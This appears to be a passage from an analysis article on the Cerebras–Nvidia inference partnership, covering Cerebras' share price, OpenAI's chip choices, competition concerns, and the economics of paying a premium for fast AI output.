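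#### OpenAI has other ways to get fast output

In August, OpenAI launched its Ultrafast mode on Cerebras systems, starting with GPT-5.6 Sol. Around the start of October, it chose Nvidia GPUs for the same mode on a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, according to 杨. Cerebras' shares fell 20% that week. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) describes another Ultrafast service, which runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times the speed of the model's standard mode.

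OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the fall by calling Cerebras a "close partner", and the shares recovered as much as 10% the following Monday. Analysts at Citi left their revenue forecasts through 2028 unchanged. They expect leading AI companies to launch new models on their own chips first and then move them to outside providers such as Cerebras. They were more concerned about Cerebras' gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products.

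OpenAI developed its first inference chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that it outperformed every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they could test on several leading open models. The tests don't show whether it can match the speed of Cerebras's wafer-sized chip for a single user. OpenAI has committed to buying capacity from Cerebras through 2028, so Jalapeño mainly threatens any later contract.

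### The share price

Investors had turned against Cerebras well before December. The shares peaked at $386.34 on 14 May. In August they fell more than 18% in premarket trading after second-quarter results missed important estimates. BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras slumps as mixed quarterly results test AI growth narrative* (2026) attributed the fall partly to doubts that Cerebras' chips could challenge Nvidia's.

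Cerebras shares closed about 46% below their IPO price on 30 November. The next day's announcement lifted them by about 26% during trading, which would have added more than $6 billion to the company's market value of $24.19 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026). They closed up 17.29%, according to Yicai's *Cerebras与英伟达达成AI推理合作，股价大涨17.29%* (2026). Prices marked "about" in the table are calculated from reported percentage changes.

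| Date | Price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $185 | Flotation |
| 30 November | about $100 | Last close before the announcement |
| 1 December, morning | $126.11 | Cerebras and Nvidia had announced the deal |
| 1 December, close | about $117 | Part of the gain had gone |
| 3 December, close | about $128 | The shares had risen further during the week |
| 4 December, close | $105.36 | The Wall Street Journal had reported on OpenAI's revenue |

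The newspaper reported that OpenAI, Cerebras' biggest customer, was running nearly 20% below its revenue target for the fourth quarter. In response, Cerebras shares fell almost 18% in the next session, and shares in Oracle, which also relies heavily on OpenAI, fell more than 9%. Cerebras shares lost about four fifths of their gain since 30 November, the day before the deal, but were still about 6% above their price that day.

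Analysts disagreed about how much the deal was worth. According to Inquisitr, Tom O'Malley of Barclays wrote that it was further evidence that Cerebras' product is not "a flash in the pan" or technically flawed, and that it would open up a larger group of customers. The stock research site GuruFocus agreed that the deal validates the technology but pointed out that it had not yet produced revenue. It calculated that investors were paying about 32 times Cerebras' expected 2026 revenue at that morning's share price.

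These views are compatible. Nvidia has the engineers to judge the wafer and a competing product it would rather sell, so its endorsement is some evidence in the wafer's favor. But the endorsement doesn't commit anyone to buying a system, and the companies disclosed no orders or financial terms. The 13 analysts in BNN Bloomberg's report rated the stock a "buy" on average, with a median price target of $207.

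### What each company gains and risks

Cerebras gains access to data centers that already run Nvidia hardware. Their operators can use the GB300 racks they own for prefill and add Cerebras wafers to offer a faster tier of service. This is easier to justify than replacing a working system with one from a much smaller company. Nvidia's name on the design may also reassure buyers who worry about relying on Cerebras.

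Nvidia's motives are less obvious, since its own Groq 3 LPX rack can also do decode. Prior suggests that Nvidia would rather keep at least half of an agent's inference on its own hardware than lose all of it to a rival. But in the earlier example of a service with 800 calls per second, Nvidia would receive less than 8% of the spending on the machines, because the service needed only four GB300 racks, while its four wafer pipelines would cost about as much as 49 of those racks. Nvidia's share would be larger for a model that needs fewer wafers, or if many prompts were missing from the cache.

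Nvidia probably gains more from its position in the rest of the data center. Operators still need GPUs for slower tiers and for training. If Dynamo routes all requests, including those that finish on a Cerebras wafer, adding Nvidia machines is easier than switching to another supplier. Without this deal, operators who wanted Cerebras' speed would have had reason to consider AMD's GPUs or Amazon's Trainium for prefill. However, Dynamo is open source, so competitors can adapt it to their own hardware.

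The deal could reduce Nvidia's LPX sales somewhat, because a customer choosing between LPX and the CS-3 can now point out that Nvidia supports both. But Nvidia can afford to lose a few such sales. It agreed to pay $17 billion for Groq's technology and staff, about 18 times the revenue Cerebras expects this year.

Cerebras takes the greater risk because it relies on a competitor for prefill hardware and routing software. Nvidia sets the price of its racks and decides who gets them first. It could also offer an operator LPX to replace the Cerebras wafers, and the operator could keep the same GPUs and much of the same software. Cerebras can limit this risk by continuing to support other companies' chips. KVPortal already works with AMD GPUs, which helps Cerebras negotiate with Nvidia even if most customers choose GB300 racks.

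The partnership also weakens one of Feldman's arguments for buying from Cerebras. In November he told analysts that long waits and high prices for GPUs created an opening for Cerebras' hardware, but customers who order the joint system need GPUs too. They can avoid the wait only by using GPU racks already installed or by running both stages on the wafers.

According to Nvidia, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November. Customers had begun installing the joint system by 1 December, so the companies had probably started working together before he left.

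#### Competition law

The two US senators who objected to the Groq deal worried that Nvidia had absorbed a competitor without a formal takeover. The Cerebras deal raises a milder version of that concern, because Cerebras remains independent, runs its own cloud and still has agreements with AMD and Amazon. But Nvidia now has close commercial ties with two of the startups that had challenged it on speed. A regulator would probably want to know whether the undisclosed terms restrict whom Cerebras can sell to or which prefill chips it can support, and whether Nvidia gives buyers of the joint system better access to scarce GPUs.

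### AMD and Amazon

AMD is no longer the only major GPU maker working with Cerebras, but it has a separate route to Cerebras' largest customer, OpenAI. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that the cloud company TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 MW of capacity over six years, using AMD's MI455X, the GPU in the Helios rack. That is about 60% of the capacity in OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, and none of it depends on wafer-scale chips.

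Amazon's plans with Cerebras have slipped. In March Amazon indicated that the combined Trainium and CS-3 service would be available in the second half of 2026, according to Burke. By August Cerebras expected it to reach Amazon Bedrock in the first quarter of 2027, according to its second-quarter results, reprinted by StorageNewsletter (2026). More of Amazon's own Trainium3SR systems should be available by then. Burke also wrote that Amazon could adjust how much Trainium and Cerebras capacity it used as demand changed. Amazon could therefore shift work away from Cerebras's wafers once its own decode chip is ready.

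### Will customers pay for speed?

Anthropic provides the clearest evidence of demand. Burke reported in March that the company charged six times its normal price for output at twice the speed and still ran short of capacity. The shortage shows that some customers will pay a steep premium, but not how many, because a small amount of reserved capacity can sell out quickly.

Whether the premium is worthwhile depends on the value of the time saved. Suppose a piece of work costs c at the standard price and keeps a person waiting T hours for output. A faster tier charges r times as much and generates output s times as fast. It pays off if an hour of that person's time is worth more than

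(r − 1) × c / (T × (1 − 1/s)).

At 50 tokens per second, a model produces 180,000 tokens in an hour, which cost $4.50 at an assumed price of $25 per million. If a fast tier charges six times the price and runs at twice the speed, the user pays an extra $22.50 to save half an hour. The fast tier is therefore worthwhile if the user's time is worth more than $45 an hour.

The calculation changes for agents because customers also pay for the history sent with every call. In the TraceLab coding sessions, output made up only 11.2% of the cost. At that share, work that produces the same 180,000 output tokens would cost about $40 in total. If the sixfold price applied to all tokens, the threshold would rise to about $400 an hour, more than most programmers earn. A provider could make the fast tier much more attractive for agents by charging the premium only on output.

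Speeds far above double justify only a somewhat higher price than double speed does, because doubling the speed already removes half of the wait. OpenAI advertises GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras at up to 14 times its standard speed. A user willing to pay at most six times the price for twice the speed would pay up to about 10 times the price for 14 times the speed, and no more than 11 times at any speed. This estimate assumes that every minute saved has the same value. People may value the last few seconds more if a quick answer keeps them from turning to another task.

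Customers can also get fast inference without Cerebras's wafer-scale chips. Er (2026) claims in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* that Sol runs five times as fast on Cerebras as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in fast mode. Sol's top speed is 750 tokens per second, so Opus's fast mode would run at about 150, which GPUs can reach. Cerebras and Nvidia therefore need enough customers for whom 150 is too slow. OpenAI may also be planning to sell speed by subscription. The Chinese site that carried 杨's article reported in September that OpenAI was preparing a $500 "Pro Max" plan with its fastest agents, possibly running on Cerebras hardware.

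#### Agents that nobody is waiting for

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, expects most of the market to have little use for such speed. His May 2026 essay distinguishes "answer inference", where a person waits for a reply, from "agentic inference", where computers carry out tasks for other computers. He thinks speed currently matters in coding because people still define the work and check the results. Once agents do the whole job, he argues, delays won't bother anyone, and storing a lot of context cheaply will matter more than fast output. In the formula, the value of an hour's wait would then fall to almost nothing, so a premium for speed would not be worth paying.

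Thompson expects agentic inference to become by far the larger market, because the number of people and the hours in their day don't limit it. He still sees a smaller market for fast chips, especially in voice assistants and wearable devices, where people notice pauses. That market might be enough to support a profitable company, but Cerebras would need a larger one to triple its revenue in 2027 and keep growing, as investors expect.

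His argument is convincing for routine overnight work, but an unattended task can still be urgent. If an agent is repairing a website that is down, the owner loses money until it finishes. Speed also matters when a project has many steps that must run one after another. A chain of 1,000 steps takes more than seven hours at 26 seconds each, but less than two hours at 7 seconds each, so a team could check the result and start another attempt on the same day.

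Thompson argues that buyers who can tolerate delays have less reason to pay for Nvidia's fast processors and expensive HBM. If he is right, the problem also affects Nvidia's half of the system.

#### Smaller models would make speed cheaper

The price of fast output also depends on the size of the models customers want. Huxiu describes Cerebras' valuation as a bet on distillation, a method of training a small model to imitate a larger one. If a model with 120 billion parameters could match today's trillion-parameter models within a year, Cerebras could serve it on a few wafers instead of dozens. Fast tokens would then cost much less to produce, and providers would need to charge a smaller premium for them. Huxiu also reports that some developers already prefer a smaller, faster model to a larger, slower one. But the bet works only if those developers remain satisfied with the smaller model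 after a more capable large one appears. GPUs would run the smaller models faster too, so Cerebras would still have to offer a speed advantage that customers notice.
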